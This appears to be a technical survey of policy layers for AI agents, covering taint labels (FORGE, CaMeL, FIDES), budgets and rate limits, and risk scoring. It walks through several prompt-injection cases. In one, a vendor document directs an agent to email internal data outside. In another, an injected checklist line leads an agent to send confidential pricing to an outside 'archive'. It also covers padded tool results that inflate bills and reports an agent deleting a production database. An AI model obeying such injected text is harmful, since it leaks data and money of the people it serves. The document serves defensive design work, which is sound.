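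A fixed clearance is crude because it stops an agent with top-secret clearance from emailing an unclassified recipient even if the agent has read nothing yet. The policy layer can instead start the session at a low level and raise that level when the agent reads something sensitive.

### Omnigent's Google Drive policy

Omnigent's Drive policy normally limits edits to documents created in the session. It becomes stricter once the agent opens a document from a set that someone has marked as confidential. From then on, the agent can write only to documents in that set.

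Suppose the agent creates `notes`, writes a paragraph in it, and then opens the confidential file `salaries`. If the agent tries to add a line to `notes`, the policy denies the edit, even though it allowed the agent to make the same kind of edit a minute earlier. More people might have access to `notes` than to `salaries`, so the edit could leak the salaries. Zaharia and colleagues describe this as the rule against writing down. The only extra fact the policy has to track is whether the agent has opened a confidential file.

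The policy doesn't check what the agent is trying to write, so it would also block a harmless line about lunch. It treats all confidential documents alike, so the agent could copy the salaries into another confidential file with different readers. It also covers only Docs, Sheets and Slides, so a separate policy is needed to stop the agent from emailing the salaries.

### How FORGE traces influence

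FORGE represents a session as a graph. Each node is an event, such as a message, tool call or tool result, and an arrow leads from one event to another that may depend on it. When the agent proposes an action, FORGE follows the arrows backward to find the earlier events that may have influenced that action.

The policies are in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. A Datalog program consists of facts and of rules for deriving more facts. In a rule, `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and." This policy blocks a message to an outsider if it may depend on both untrusted input and sensitive data:

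```
Tainted(x) :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).

HasSecret(x) :- SensitiveInput(x).
HasSecret(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), HasSecret(y).

Deny(x) :- ExternalSend(x), Tainted(x), HasSecret(x).
```

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. Because this definition is recursive, the label passes along a chain of any length, for example from a web page to a summary to a second agent's email. The Datalog engine applies the rules until they produce no new facts, which always happens eventually because the graph has a finite number of events.

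In the main example from Palumbo and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarize a vendor's document and email the summary. The document contains an instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The rules label the events as follows:

| Event | What happens | Tainted | Has secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_0$ | A system message sets up the agent | No | No |
| $v_1$ | The user makes the request | No | No |
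| $v_2$ | The agent calls `read_file` on the vendor's document | No | No |
| $v_3$ | The document comes back with the injected instruction | Yes, untrusted input | No |
| $v_4$ | The agent calls `read_file` on a sensitive internal file | Yes, through $v_3$ | No |
| $v_5$ | The internal file comes back | Yes, through $v_4$ | Yes, sensitive input |
| $v_6$ | The agent calls `send_email` with an outside recipient | Yes | Yes |

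All three conditions hold for $v_6$, so FORGE denies the email. The internal file is tainted because the vendor's text may have determined which file the agent opened, even though the vendor couldn't have changed the file's contents.

If the agent had skipped the internal file, the email would have been tainted but not secret, and this rule would have allowed it. This lets the agent send an outsider a summary of the vendor's document, but the agent could also follow instructions in the document to send a phishing message. If the agent had read only the internal file, the email would have been secret but not tainted, and the rule would still have allowed it. This relies on the agent doing what the user wants when no attacker has influenced it. To stop an agent from leaking a secret by mistake, the developer needs a rule that checks confidentiality alone.

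The graph is particularly useful when several agents work at once. A log might show that one agent read a web page just before another sent an email. In the graph, the email depends on the page only if information passed from the first agent to the second.

### Labels on a session or on single values

The simplest alternative to a graph is to give the whole session one sensitivity label that can only rise. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) sets this label to the level of the most sensitive data that any tool in the session handles. If the level is confidential or higher, the session can't include a tool that sends data out.

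Their catalog has 32 tools governed by 16 policies. In the default mode, every tool in a session must have clearance for the session's level, and the system rejects 79.2% of pairs of policies and 95.5% of triples. Without this requirement, it rejects 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples. These rates show how quickly a single label becomes restrictive as a session uses more tools, but they don't measure how much real work the system would block, because they cover all possible combinations, including many that nobody would want.

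Labeling individual values instead of the whole session allows more actions, but only if untrusted text stays out of the deciding model's context. In 2023 Willison proposed using a planning model that calls the tools without reading untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads the text but has no tools.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines this division with labels. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

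1. The planning model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from an untrusted document, the quarantined model extracts it. The interpreter stores it in a variable, with labels for where the value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the labels on the arguments and allows or denies the call.

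Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in meeting notes. An injected instruction in the notes can't add a step to the program, but it can get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address. The address's label shows that it came from the notes, so the policy can deny the call.

CaMeL has trouble with a request such as "do the tasks on my to-do list," because the planning model has to write the program without seeing the list. FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, is more flexible. It hides a tool result in a variable only if showing the result would make the planning model's context less trusted or more confidential. The model can pass the variable on without seeing its contents, for instance to forward the user's latest three emails to a colleague on Slack. The emails are untrusted, but they didn't influence the decision to send them or the choice of recipient.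 If the model needs to see the contents, it can open the variable, and its context then takes on the variable's trust and confidentiality label.

Labels on a tool call's arguments can miss data that affects whether the call runs. If a plan pays an invoice only when an email contains the word "urgent," the email determines whether the payment happens, even if every argument of the payment is trusted. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) calls this implicit propagation. In explicit propagation, pieces of the tainted data appear in the result. *SPA* (2026) handles implicit propagation by checking the whole plan before it runs and giving each step in a branch or loop the label of the data that controls it. FIDES guarantees only that secrets don't flow directly to public places. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing all implicit leaks would be too restrictive, because the agent could hardly do anything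 publicly visible after reading a secret.

### Why FORGE labels too much

FORGE can't determine which parts of the context a model used to produce an output, so it draws an arrow to the output from every message in the context. If the user in the vendor example asked the agent to email an outsider the lunch menu, FORGE would deny that email too, because the vendor's document and the internal file are still in the context. Within a single conversation, the graph is therefore almost as coarse as one label for the whole session. It is more precise when the work is spread over several contexts, or when a rule refers to the origin of a particular argument.

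The problem, called label creep, is older than agents. In 1969 Clark Weissman introduced a scheme in which opening a file raised its label to the highest level of any file the user had open. If someone looked up a word while writing a secret report, the dictionary became secret.

In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) try to identify which inputs a model actually used. They train a classifier on annotated examples to judge whether an input influenced the output, based on the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. In 120 steps from runs of an agent under attack, *Sightline* removed half of the unnecessary labels. A policy that blocks consequential calls with untrusted labels still stopped all 34 of the attacker's calls.

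*Sightline* also missed about 4% of the real influences in that test. Its guarantee holds on average if new calls resemble the ones used for calibration, and attackers will look for calls that don't. *Sightline* could reduce needless interruptions, but labeling too much is safer for a rule that must never fail.

### When labels block useful work

The main objection to all these designs is that labels accumulate until the agent can't do its job. Under the FORGE policy above, an agent that checks a supplier's website and then opens the payroll can't email anyone outside the company for the rest of the session. A team that has this problem every day may well turn the policy off.

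One remedy is to split the work into separate contexts. Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues suggest dividing long chains of tools into shorter ones and checking each separately. Palumbo and colleagues did something similar with OpenClaw. Its sessions normally share one memory, so a health problem the owner mentions in private can come up when their manager asks about scheduling. The researchers replaced the single agent with four, one each for the owner, the manager, the project team and outside clients. Each has its own files, and only four of the twelve possible query routes between them are open.

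Splitting helps only if little information crosses between the contexts, since a full copy of the owner's calendar would have to carry its label. In one scenario, the manager's agent asks whether Alex is free this week. The owner's agent drafts an answer that mentions doctor's appointments and a failed client pitch. FORGE rejects the draft because the policy allows times but no reasons. A model then rewrites the draft without access to the original records, so it can remove details but can't look up new ones. The final answer contains only the times. However, a language model checks whether the answer includes reasons, and it could miss one that is worded unusually.

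This check is a trusted release step, which deliberately removes a label. Removing a confidentiality label is called declassification, and marking untrusted data as trusted is called endorsement. In FIDES, the planning model can ask a quarantined model a question and restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list. Such an answer is too short to carry an injected instruction, so a policy may let it influence a consequential action. However, a wrong answer can still cause harm if the question is whether to pay an invoice.

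A release step can also compare an outgoing message with the secrets it might reveal. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that intercepts every call that writes or shares something. Where necessary, the software uses an isolated model to compare the protected records with the proposed output. This model doesn't see the agent's conversation, so an outsider can't use that conversation to influence it. Under this system, agents completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, slightly fewer than the 75.9% completed under the best prompt-based defense.

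Another FORGE policy allows a tainted message without a release step if every destination comes from the user's request or another trusted source. It denies calls with an empty destination field, because a check that every destination is trusted would otherwise pass when there are none. Agents completed far more tasks under this policy than under FIDES's rules, but an attacker could still influence the content of messages to permitted recipients.

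The remaining option is to ask a person. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) let the agent ask the user to endorse the data instead of approving each call. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls. But the endorsement covers the whole email, including any injected instruction the user overlooked.

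Kolluri and colleagues also tell the agent which labels and policies apply, so it can plan around them. On one benchmark, FIDES needed up to 1.9 times as many interventions as their design. No people took part, so the researchers assumed approval and counted the calls in successful runs that would have needed it.

They chose not to offer the equivalent for secrets, where a single approval would make a confidential document public for the rest of the session. Whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, so the agent has to ask about each message separately.

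## Setting budgets and rate limits

Taint labels restrict what an agent may do with the data it has read, but not how often it acts. A sales agent has good reason to email a customer. Zaharia and colleagues point out that if it sends thousands of emails, it probably has a bug or is following an attacker's instructions. The policy layer can detect this only by counting the agent's emails.

A budget caps a running total, such as $500 in refunds or 200 emails, so it limits how large a loss can get. A rate limit caps use per unit of time, such as ten emails a minute. It limits how quickly a loss grows, which gives people time to notice, and it protects the mail server from a sudden load.

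Most agents need both a budget and a rate limit. An agent limited to ten emails a minute can still send 14,400 in a day. A budget of 200 emails a day caps that total, but without a rate limit the agent can send all 200 within seconds, before anyone sees that the first one was wrong.

### Three ways to count calls

The simplest rate limit uses a fixed window. It counts the calls in each clock minute and resets to zero when the next minute begins. With a limit of 60 calls per minute, an agent can make 60 calls in the last second of one minute and another 60 in the first second of the next, which is 120 calls in about two seconds without breaking the limit.

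A sliding window counts the calls in the 60 seconds before the current one, so it never admits more than 60 in any minute. The policy layer has to store the time of every recent call, up to 60 timestamps for each user instead of one count. Dogwood's conditions on session history work this way. In an example from AWS, a rule allows three transfers in any five minutes and denies the fourth.

If denied calls count toward a rate limit, an agent that retries every second stays blocked indefinitely, because its failed attempts keep the time window full. AgentCore avoids this by recording denied calls as errors, which don't count toward the limit.

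A token bucket allows short bursts but limits the long-run average. The bucket holds at most $b$ tokens and gains $r$ tokens per second until it is full. Each call uses one token, and the policy layer denies calls while the bucket is empty. (These tokens are permits and have nothing to do with the tokens a model reads.) The agent can start with at most $b$ tokens and gain at most $rT$ more in $T$ seconds, so the number of calls in that time is

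$$N(T) \le b + rT.$$

Suppose the bucket holds at most $b=20$ tokens and refills at $r=1$ token per second. An agent that has been idle requests 50 calls at once. The policy layer allows 20 and denies 30. Ten seconds later, the bucket has ten tokens, enough for ten more calls. In any minute, the agent can make at most $20+60=80$ calls. A developer who wants to allow bursts of 20 but never more than 60 calls a minute can lower the refill rate to 40 tokens a minute.

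| Method | What it stores | Most calls in any 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, 60 a minute | A count and the window's start time | 120 |
| Sliding window, 60 a minute | Up to 60 timestamps | 60 |
| Token bucket, $b=20$, $r=1$ per second | The number of tokens and the time of the last refill | 80 |

A simple test may not reveal which method a product uses. *AgentWall* (2026), which presents a safety layer for agents on a user's computer, reports a test with a limit of 30 command calls in 60 seconds. The layer allowed the first 30 of 35 calls and denied the rest. A fixed window would give the same result if all 35 calls fell within it, so a tester should also send calls on both sides of a minute boundary.

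### Calls that run at the same time

Agents often request several tool calls at once, and a budget rule that works for sequential calls can fail when calls overlap. InfoQ describes an example from AWS in which a policy caps total transfers at $5,000 and an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 simultaneously. If the rule sums completed transfers, the total is zero at every check because none has finished, so the policy allows all three and the agent moves $6,000. If the rule sums requested transfers, the totals are $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000, so the policy denies the third.

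Summing requests works only if the checks happen one at a time, as they do within an AgentCore session. Otherwise, two checks can read the same old total before either updates it. Khan (2026) tested this in *Token Budgets* with parallel agents sharing one budget. The agents exceeded the cap in all 30 runs with an ordinary counter, but never with a lock, which lets only one agent at a time read and update the counter.

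Another drawback is that a transfer counts toward the limit even if the bank rejects it. The agent may have moved no money and still have to wait until the failed requests drop out of the time window.

### Reserving part of a budget

A reservation sets money aside before the call and corrects the total afterwards. Let $B$ be the cap, $C$ the amount the agent has already spent, $R$ the amount reserved for calls in progress, and $q$ the most the new call could cost.

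1. **Reserve.** The policy layer checks whether

$$C + R + q \le B.$$

If so, it adds $q$ to $R$ and lets the call run; otherwise, it denies the call. The check and the addition must be a single step that no other call can interrupt.

2. **Commit.** If the call succeeds, the policy layer subtracts $q$ from $R$ and adds the actual cost to $C$.
3. **Release.** If the call certainly had no effect, the policy layer subtracts $q$ from $R$ and leaves $C$ unchanged.

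With a cap of $5,000 and transfers of $2,000 each, this might go as follows:

| Event | Committed | Reserved | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent requests transfer 1 | $0 | $2,000 | Allow |
| It requests transfer 2 | $0 | $4,000 | Allow |
| It requests transfer 3 | $0 | $4,000 | Deny, since the total would be $6,000 |
| Transfer 1 succeeds | $2,000 | $2,000 | |
| The bank rejects transfer 2 | $2,000 | $0 | |
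| The agent requests transfer 3 again | $2,000 | $2,000 | Allow |
| Transfer 3 times out | $2,000 | $2,000 | |
| The agent requests transfer 4 | $2,000 | $2,000 | Deny, since the total could be $6,000 |

After the timeout, nobody knows whether transfer 3 went through. The safe choice is to keep the $2,000 reserved until someone checks the bank's records. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that releases a reservation only when the operation definitely never started. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it charges the full reserved amount. Khan's software is stricter and forfeits the reserved amount after any failed call.

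PolicyLayer, a policy product, restores the quota a call used if the tool's response shows that the call failed. This is reasonable for tools that report failures reliably. But if a tool reports an error for a payment that went through, every retry will pass the budget check even though money moves each time. Counting failed calls against the budget is stricter, but a tool that often times out can then use up the budget without doing any work.

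The reservation has to be in durable storage before the call starts, or a crash could erase the record of a payment that is already under way. The policy layer should also reject negative amounts, because a transfer of −$3,000 would add $3,000 to the remaining budget.

### Model calls, whose price comes afterwards

A harness can read the amount of a transfer from the tool call, but it can't calculate the price of a model call until the call is over, because the price depends on how much the model writes. Khan collected 63 confirmed cases, mostly from public GitHub issues, in which agents used more than their users intended. The most expensive cost one user about $2,150. In the wider collection of 110 reports, which also includes missing features and requests for them, the largest group concerned agents that kept retrying something.

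To reserve money for a model call, the policy layer needs an upper bound on its price. It can estimate the number of input tokens and set a maximum for the output. Suppose a model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. For a call with 40,000 input tokens and at most 4,000 output tokens, the policy layer reserves

$$40{,}000 \times \frac{\$3}{10^6} + 4{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{10^6} = \$0.18.$$

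If the model writes only 800 tokens, the call costs $0.132 and the policy layer releases the other $0.048.

A safe input estimate has to be high, so it reserves more money than the call usually costs. Khan's default method reserves four to six times the actual cost, while a version that learns from earlier calls reserves a median of 2.11 times. Counting with the provider's tokenizer is nearly exact but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. The surplus returns to the budget after the call, so the main effect of a high estimate is that the policy layer may refuse parallel calls that would have fit within the budget.

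According to Khan, the bound fails for reasoning models because providers also bill for hidden reasoning tokens, which the output limit doesn't cover. For these models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's limits on reasoning. This is a serious limitation because many leading models now reason before they answer.

Many products don't reserve anything and only check the total between calls. In Redpanda's *Set Up Budgets*, for example, the gateway rejects an agent's next model request once its spending has reached the limit. The call that crosses the limit still runs. If the agent can have $k$ model calls in progress, each costing at most $m$, then

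$$\text{total spending} < B + km,$$

because every call started while the recorded total was below $B$. With a cap of $10, eight parallel calls and at most $0.18 per call, the agent can spend up to $11.44. A developer who knows this can simply set the cap lower.

Limits on the number of steps are a poor substitute for a cap on spending. When Khan tested the step limits of three agent frameworks against a cap of about half a cent, spending reached as much as 1,395% of the cap. A step also gets more expensive as a session goes on, because the harness sends the earlier tool results to the model again each time. If the first prompt has $P$ tokens and every tool result adds $T$, the total input over $N$ model calls is

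$$NP + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,T,$$

as Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, explain. With $P=2{,}000$ and $T=1{,}000$, ten calls use 65,000 input tokens and a hundred calls use 5.15 million, about 79 times as many. (Providers often charge less for input they have recently processed, which lowers the bill but not the token count.)

An attacker who controls the results of one approved tool can run up the victim's bill. The tool returns a long, padded page and suggests fetching the next one, and the victim pays for all of that text again on each later call. A spending cap stops the bill from growing but may also stop the user's task. Shortening old tool results reduces the cost without ending the session. In tests with two providers, agents given shortened results completed 10 and 11 of 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, compared with 2 of 12 when the software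 deleted those results.

### Which total a call counts toward

A cap also needs a scope, which determines whose calls share the counter. In AgentCore, the caller chooses the session identifier, and AWS warns that each new session starts a new count. If refunds are capped at $500 per session and the application opens a session for each conversation, a user's agent can refund $10,000 over 20 conversations without anybody trying to cheat.

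To limit a user's total, the policy layer has to tie the counter to something that lasts longer than a session and the caller can't replace, such as a verified user identity or the account that pays. Privy, which provides digital wallets for other companies' apps, lets developers cap transfers over a rolling 24 hours with a separate count for each wallet address, so starting a new conversation doesn't reset the count.

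Several caps can apply to the same call. If each scope $k$ has its own cap and totals, the policy layer allows the call only if

$$C_k + R_k + q \le B_k \quad\text{for every scope } k.$$

Suppose a user has already received $650 in refunds today through earlier sessions and now opens a new one:

| Scope | Cap | Spent or reserved | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| This session | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| This user, today | $800 | $650 | $150 |
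| The refund tool, today | $5,000 | $3,900 | $1,100 |
| All agents in the organization, today | $20,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 |

The policy layer denies a $200 refund because it would exceed the user's daily cap, although the other three caps leave room for it. It allows a $120 refund and adds the amount to all four totals. If the policy layer reserves the amount against one cap at a time and the third reservation fails, it has to undo the first two. Otherwise, denied calls would slowly use up the other budgets.

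If every agent started by another agent gets a fresh budget, an agent can exceed its own cap by delegating work. The system in *Agent libOS* charges each operation to the agent that performs it and to every agent above it in the chain of delegation. Khan's software instead divides the parent agent's remaining budget among the new agents, so their shares can't add up to more than the parent had left.

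The organization's cap limits the total loss, but if it is the only cap, a single runaway agent could quickly use up the whole amount and leave everyone else's agents unable to work. An attacker could do this deliberately. Caps per user and per tool keep one agent's failure from stopping the rest.

### Pausing, slowing down and cutting off

A spending cap can restrict an agent in stages. Omnigent's cost policy tracks a session's spending on model calls against two thresholds. When spending crosses the lower one, the policy pauses the session so the user can decide whether to continue. At the hard cap, it blocks the expensive model until the agent switches to a cheaper one. A platform team can add a daily cap per user, so that nobody avoids the session cap by opening many conversations.

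Switching to a cheaper model when a session reaches its hard cap suits long tasks, since the agent can still finish the work. But the cap then doesn't limit total spending, because the cheaper model also costs money. A team that needs a firm limit has to add another cap that covers every model. It also needs separate counters for paid tools, whose charges don't appear in the total for model calls.

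*SPOQ* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating several coding agents, recommends a warning at 80% of the limit, a slowdown at 90% and a halt at 100%. In one of its case studies, a single runaway agent used about $15 in tokens before anyone noticed. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* advises slowing agents down when use stays high and cutting off individual runaway sessions. A retry loop that is only slowed down keeps wasting money.

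AgentCore's gateway has had rate limits since August 2026. A developer chooses how to group traffic, for example by tool, model or the user named in an identity token, and sets a limit for each group. A request has to pass all the limits that apply to it. According to AWS's *Rate limit metrics*, the gateway can limit three things:

- **Requests** per second or per minute, which it checks before it forwards the call.
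- **Tokens** per minute, for model calls only. The gateway estimates the input first and records the actual total after the response, so use can exceed the limit for a short time.
- **Connections**, meaning the number of requests in progress at the same moment.

AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* argues for limits on requests, tokens, and open connections because a retry loop produces many requests, a difficult reasoning task uses many tokens, and a long research job may hold a connection open while sending very little.

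In one of AWS's examples, each caller may send 300 requests and use 50,000 tokens a minute. That would let one caller use 72 million tokens a day, and the gateway can't set limits over periods longer than a minute. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* warns that the limits fail open by default, letting requests through when the rate limit service is unavailable or the gateway can't determine which group a request belongs to. Setting a caller's rate to zero blocks that caller, but the change can take 30 seconds to apply.

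Neither of AgentCore's two kinds of limit can total refunds across sessions. The gateway's rate limits count requests and tokens but not refunded dollars, and rules about session history can sum dollars only within one session. A company that wants a daily cap on each customer's refunds can have its own trusted application assign one session per customer, or enforce the cap in the payment system. The payment system is the better place because its total also includes refunds that didn't go through the gateway.

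### Choosing a cap

The cap should be above what legitimate work needs and below what the organization can afford to lose. To find the lower bound, a team can run the agent with the policy in logging mode and record how much each task uses. The upper bound is the tolerable loss, minus any amount by which the agent can exceed the cap before the check takes effect. If $U$ is the highest normal use, $L$ the tolerable loss and $v$ the possible overshoot, the team needs

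$$U \le B \le L - v.$$

Suppose the largest legitimate total in a thousand refund sessions was $420, the shop can absorb a loss of $1,000 per session, and reservations prevent any overshoot. A $500 cap leaves some room for unusual cases and keeps the loss well under $1,000. If the shop could absorb only $300, no single cap would both allow the $420 session and keep the loss within that limit. The shop could then set the cap at $300 and have a person approve anything above it, or send large refunds to a separate process.

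In tests by Zhang, Xia and colleagues, the most expensive harmless session cost $0.025 and the most expensive attack cost $3.404. They set the cutoff at $0.10, four times the harmless maximum. Of 69 attack sessions with known prices, 51 crossed the cutoff. A cutoff would not have stopped the other 18, but each of those cost less than $0.10. This was a favorable case, since real workloads vary much more than these short test tasks and the gap between normal use and an attack will often be narrower.

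The right rate limit depends on how long someone takes to react to a fault. If nobody looks at the agent overnight, a fault could continue for eight hours. With a token bucket, the agent can send at most $b+8r$ emails in that time, where $b$ is the largest burst allowed and $r$ is the hourly rate. A team that could tolerate 400 wrong emails and wants to allow bursts of 40 should therefore set $r$ to 45 or less. If normal work needs a higher rate, the team needs a daily budget or an alert that wakes somebody up.

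Caps that are too tight can prevent an agent from completing its tasks. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, replayed scripted tool calls with simulated faults and unsafe requests. When they added argument checks, rate limits and cost budgets to a policy, calls fell from 3.3 to 1.7 times the necessary minimum, and task success fell from 35.6% to 13.3%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the budgets from that of the argument checks, and it didn't include a language model that could have adjusted after a denial. The drop in task success is still large enough that a team should test a new cap on real tasks before enforcing it.

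The right cap also changes with the model. *SPOQ* recommends a budget of 50,000 input tokens for a standard task. With the prompt and result sizes in the earlier example, an agent would exceed that on its ninth model call. Shortly before the researchers behind *AGIBenchmark* (2026) fixed the limits for their tests of AI agents, they found that even their most generous output limits cut off successful work by models that reason by default, and had to raise them. A team that switches models should measure normal use again. (Some systems learn their thresholds from past runs instead.)

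### Harm that doesn't depend on quantity

A budget is most useful when it counts something closely tied to the harm it is meant to limit. A limit of 20 emails does little if each call to `send_email` can have 5,000 recipients, so the policy layer should count recipients. Likewise, it should count the records that database queries return rather than the queries. If it can't know the size of a result until the query has run, it can require the query to include a maximum and reserve that many records from the budget beforehand.

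Even with a well-chosen unit, a budget limits only quantity. An attacker who knows that refunds are capped at $500 a day can take $499 every day, because the cap applies equally to fraudulent and legitimate refunds. A budget also doesn't help when the first call does all the damage. A single email can leak a merger plan, and a budget of one deletion a day would have let PocketOS's agent delete the production database.

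## Using risk scores

A budget counts one kind of thing, such as refunds or recipients. But the danger of an email depends on several facts, including who will receive it, what it contains and what the agent read beforehand. A risk score combines these facts into one number, which the policy layer compares with a threshold. Scores are easy to invent, but a badly chosen one can block ordinary work and still let an attack through.

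### Risk in place of clearances

Risk scores, like the Bell-LaPadula rules, come from military work on classified information. In December 2004, JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, told the Pentagon that its classification system was close to unworkable. The Washington Times (2004) reported that frustrated military personnel often bypassed the system, for instance by underclassifying documents to carry them between meeting sites. The panel complained that the system had no way to trade security against operational need.

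JASON wanted access to depend on the risk of each transaction. For example, showing a cleared person a document once on a secure screen is less risky than giving them a paper copy. The panel suggested measuring access in tokens, where one token is the risk of letting an average person with secret clearance view one document on a screen for a day. The Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004) noted that the panel hadn't analyzed the obstacles to adopting such a system. The panel also gave no method for calculating the risk.

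Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, proposed one. They defined the risk of an access as the expected damage:

$$\text{risk} = \text{probability of damage} \times \text{value of damage}.$$

The system allows an access if the risk is below a "soft boundary" and denies it above a "hard boundary." In between, it allows the access but takes precautions, such as extra auditing, and subtracts the excess over the soft boundary from the user's risk budget. If the boundaries are 100 and 1,000 units, an access with a risk of 250 uses 150 units of the budget. An organization can move the boundaries in an emergency, which gives it the adjustable control that JASON wanted.

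The probability is hard to determine. For the chance that someone gives in to the temptation to leak a document, Cheng and colleagues use the person's clearance $c$ and the document's sensitivity $s$. With their example settings, the formula is

$$T=\frac{10^{\,s-c}}{11-s},\qquad P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(T-3)}}.$$

For a person with clearance 5, this gives a 5.6% chance of leaking a level-5 document, 27% for level 6, and almost 100% for level 7. Bell-LaPadula would forbid the person from reading documents at level 6 or 7, while this system might allow level 6 and charge for it.

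However, $P$ never falls below 4.7%, even when the most trusted person reads the least sensitive document. That minimum comes from the shape of the curve, not from any record of leaks. Cheng and colleagues admit that their probabilities are guesses but argue that every access decision is a guess about the future. That is fair, but people can easily mistake a number calculated from guesses for a measurement.

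Few organizations adopted risk-based access control. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) suggests that simpler permissions worked well enough for people, who act slowly and fear the consequences of abusing their access. It argues that agents need stricter controls because they act at machine speed and punishment doesn't deter them.

### A score for one call

Sigdel and Baral score each tool call by adding three ratings, one each for the tool, its arguments and the context:

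$$R = w_t\,r(\text{tool}) + w_a\,r(\text{arguments}) + w_c\,r(\text{context}).$$

The weights $w$ determine how much each rating counts. The call needs approval if $R$ is at or above a threshold $\tau$. Suppose the ratings go from 0 to 1, the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $\tau = 0.6$:

| Call | Tool | Arguments | Context | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email a colleague at the start of a session | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.35 | Allow |
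| Email a stranger at the start of a session | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.59 | Allow |
| Email a stranger after reading a confidential file | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.75 | Pause |
| Read the payroll after reading an untrusted web page | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.55 | Allow |

The score distinguishes the two emails to strangers by what the agent read beforehand, which a stateless rule can't do. But the payroll call goes through even though its arguments and context have the worst possible ratings. With these weights, no call to a tool rated 0.1 can reach the threshold. Whenever ratings are added, a low one can offset the others. Cheng and colleagues instead multiply probability by damage, but then if someone wrongly estimates the probability as close to zero, the risk looks negligible however large the damage. Anything the agent must never do therefore needs its own forbid rule, which no score can override.

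Sigdel and Baral's strictest policy kept the argument checks and budgets, and added risk-based approvals and software that removes secrets from outputs. With these additions, the share of unsafe actions blocked rose from 59.7% to 68.1%, while task success fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. The policy requested approval only about once in 45 tasks, so the test provides little evidence about how well the risk score works.

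### A score for a whole session

Risk can also build up over many calls. Cheng and colleagues point out that a collection of documents can be more sensitive than any single document in it, and that adding up the risk of each access captures this.

Omnigent's risk policy, which Zaharia and colleagues describe, keeps a running total for each session:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + p(e_t),$$

where $p(e_t)$ is the number of points for event $e_t$. Users choose the points. A routine call might add one or two, and a highly confidential document many more. Once the total reaches the threshold, actions such as sending an email need approval.

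Sinha and Zaharia demonstrated this policy on an agent that reviews a company's vendors. The agent can fetch a checklist from a shared wiki, open vendor documents, and email a summary to the reviewers. An attacker added a line to the checklist, disguised as a record-keeping step, telling the agent to also send the summary to an outside "compliance archive". Without a policy, the agent sent confidential pricing terms there.

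Sinha and Zaharia then gave each document 30 points and set the policy to block emails once the total reached 50. The agent read two documents, which brought the total to 60, so the policy blocked its email. They conclude that "no single-action rule could have caught this," because the blocked email was the same kind that is sent in a legitimate review.

That is wrong for this attack. The legitimate email goes to the reviewers and the attacker's goes to an outside address, so a stateless rule that allows only the reviewers' address would have stopped the theft. It would also have made fewer mistakes than the score:

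| Email | Score | Score policy | Recipient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the attacker, after two documents | 60 | Deny | Deny |
| To the reviewers, after two documents | 60 | Deny | Allow |
| To the attacker, after one document | 30 | Allow | Deny |
| To the reviewers, after one document | 30 | Allow | Allow |

Changing the threshold wouldn't help. After two documents, the stolen summary and the legitimate one both score 60, so any threshold that blocks one blocks the other. The policy also adds no points for reading the checklist, where the attack came from.

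Sinha and Zaharia mention that the policy can require approval instead of denying the email. The reviewers would get their summary, but someone would have to approve every two-document review and notice when the recipient was wrong. A theft after only one document would still go through without approval.

The case for risk scores is stronger when an agent has to email people who can't be listed in advance, such as a sales agent contacting new customers. What the agent has read may then be the best available warning. A sensible policy could allow emails to known recipients under the ordinary rules and apply the session score only to emails to everyone else.

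### How RATION works

Du and colleagues, at the AI company Perplexity and two universities, built RATION mainly to limit the damage from prompt injection. It takes some limits from the user's request and others from past runs of similar tasks. It compares each quantity with its own limit instead of adding the quantities into one score.

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a report to Alice in at most two messages.

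1. Before deployment, a model sorts past requests into categories, such as "report delivery." For each category, RATION lists the tools that agents used. It also sets thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact outsiders, and the number of tokens. Each threshold is normally the 95th percentile of past runs without attacks, so about 95% of those runs stayed within it.
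2. When the request arrives, a model chooses its category and extracts any limits the user stated. Here, Alice is the only permitted recipient and the agent may send two emails. The model does this before the agent reads any documents that might contain an injected instruction.
3. As the agent works, ordinary code checks every call. It denies a call that uses a tool missing from the list or breaks one of the user's limits, and tells the agent which rule it broke.
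4. If a call would exceed a threshold from past runs, the code holds it and tells the agent to reread the user's request. It then multiplies that threshold by 1.5. The agent can drop the call or propose it again.

The thresholds in step 4 are meant to catch harm from repeated actions. In one example from Du and colleagues, an injected log entry gets an agent to restart a service again and again. The agent is allowed to restart it, but repeated restarts keep the service offline.

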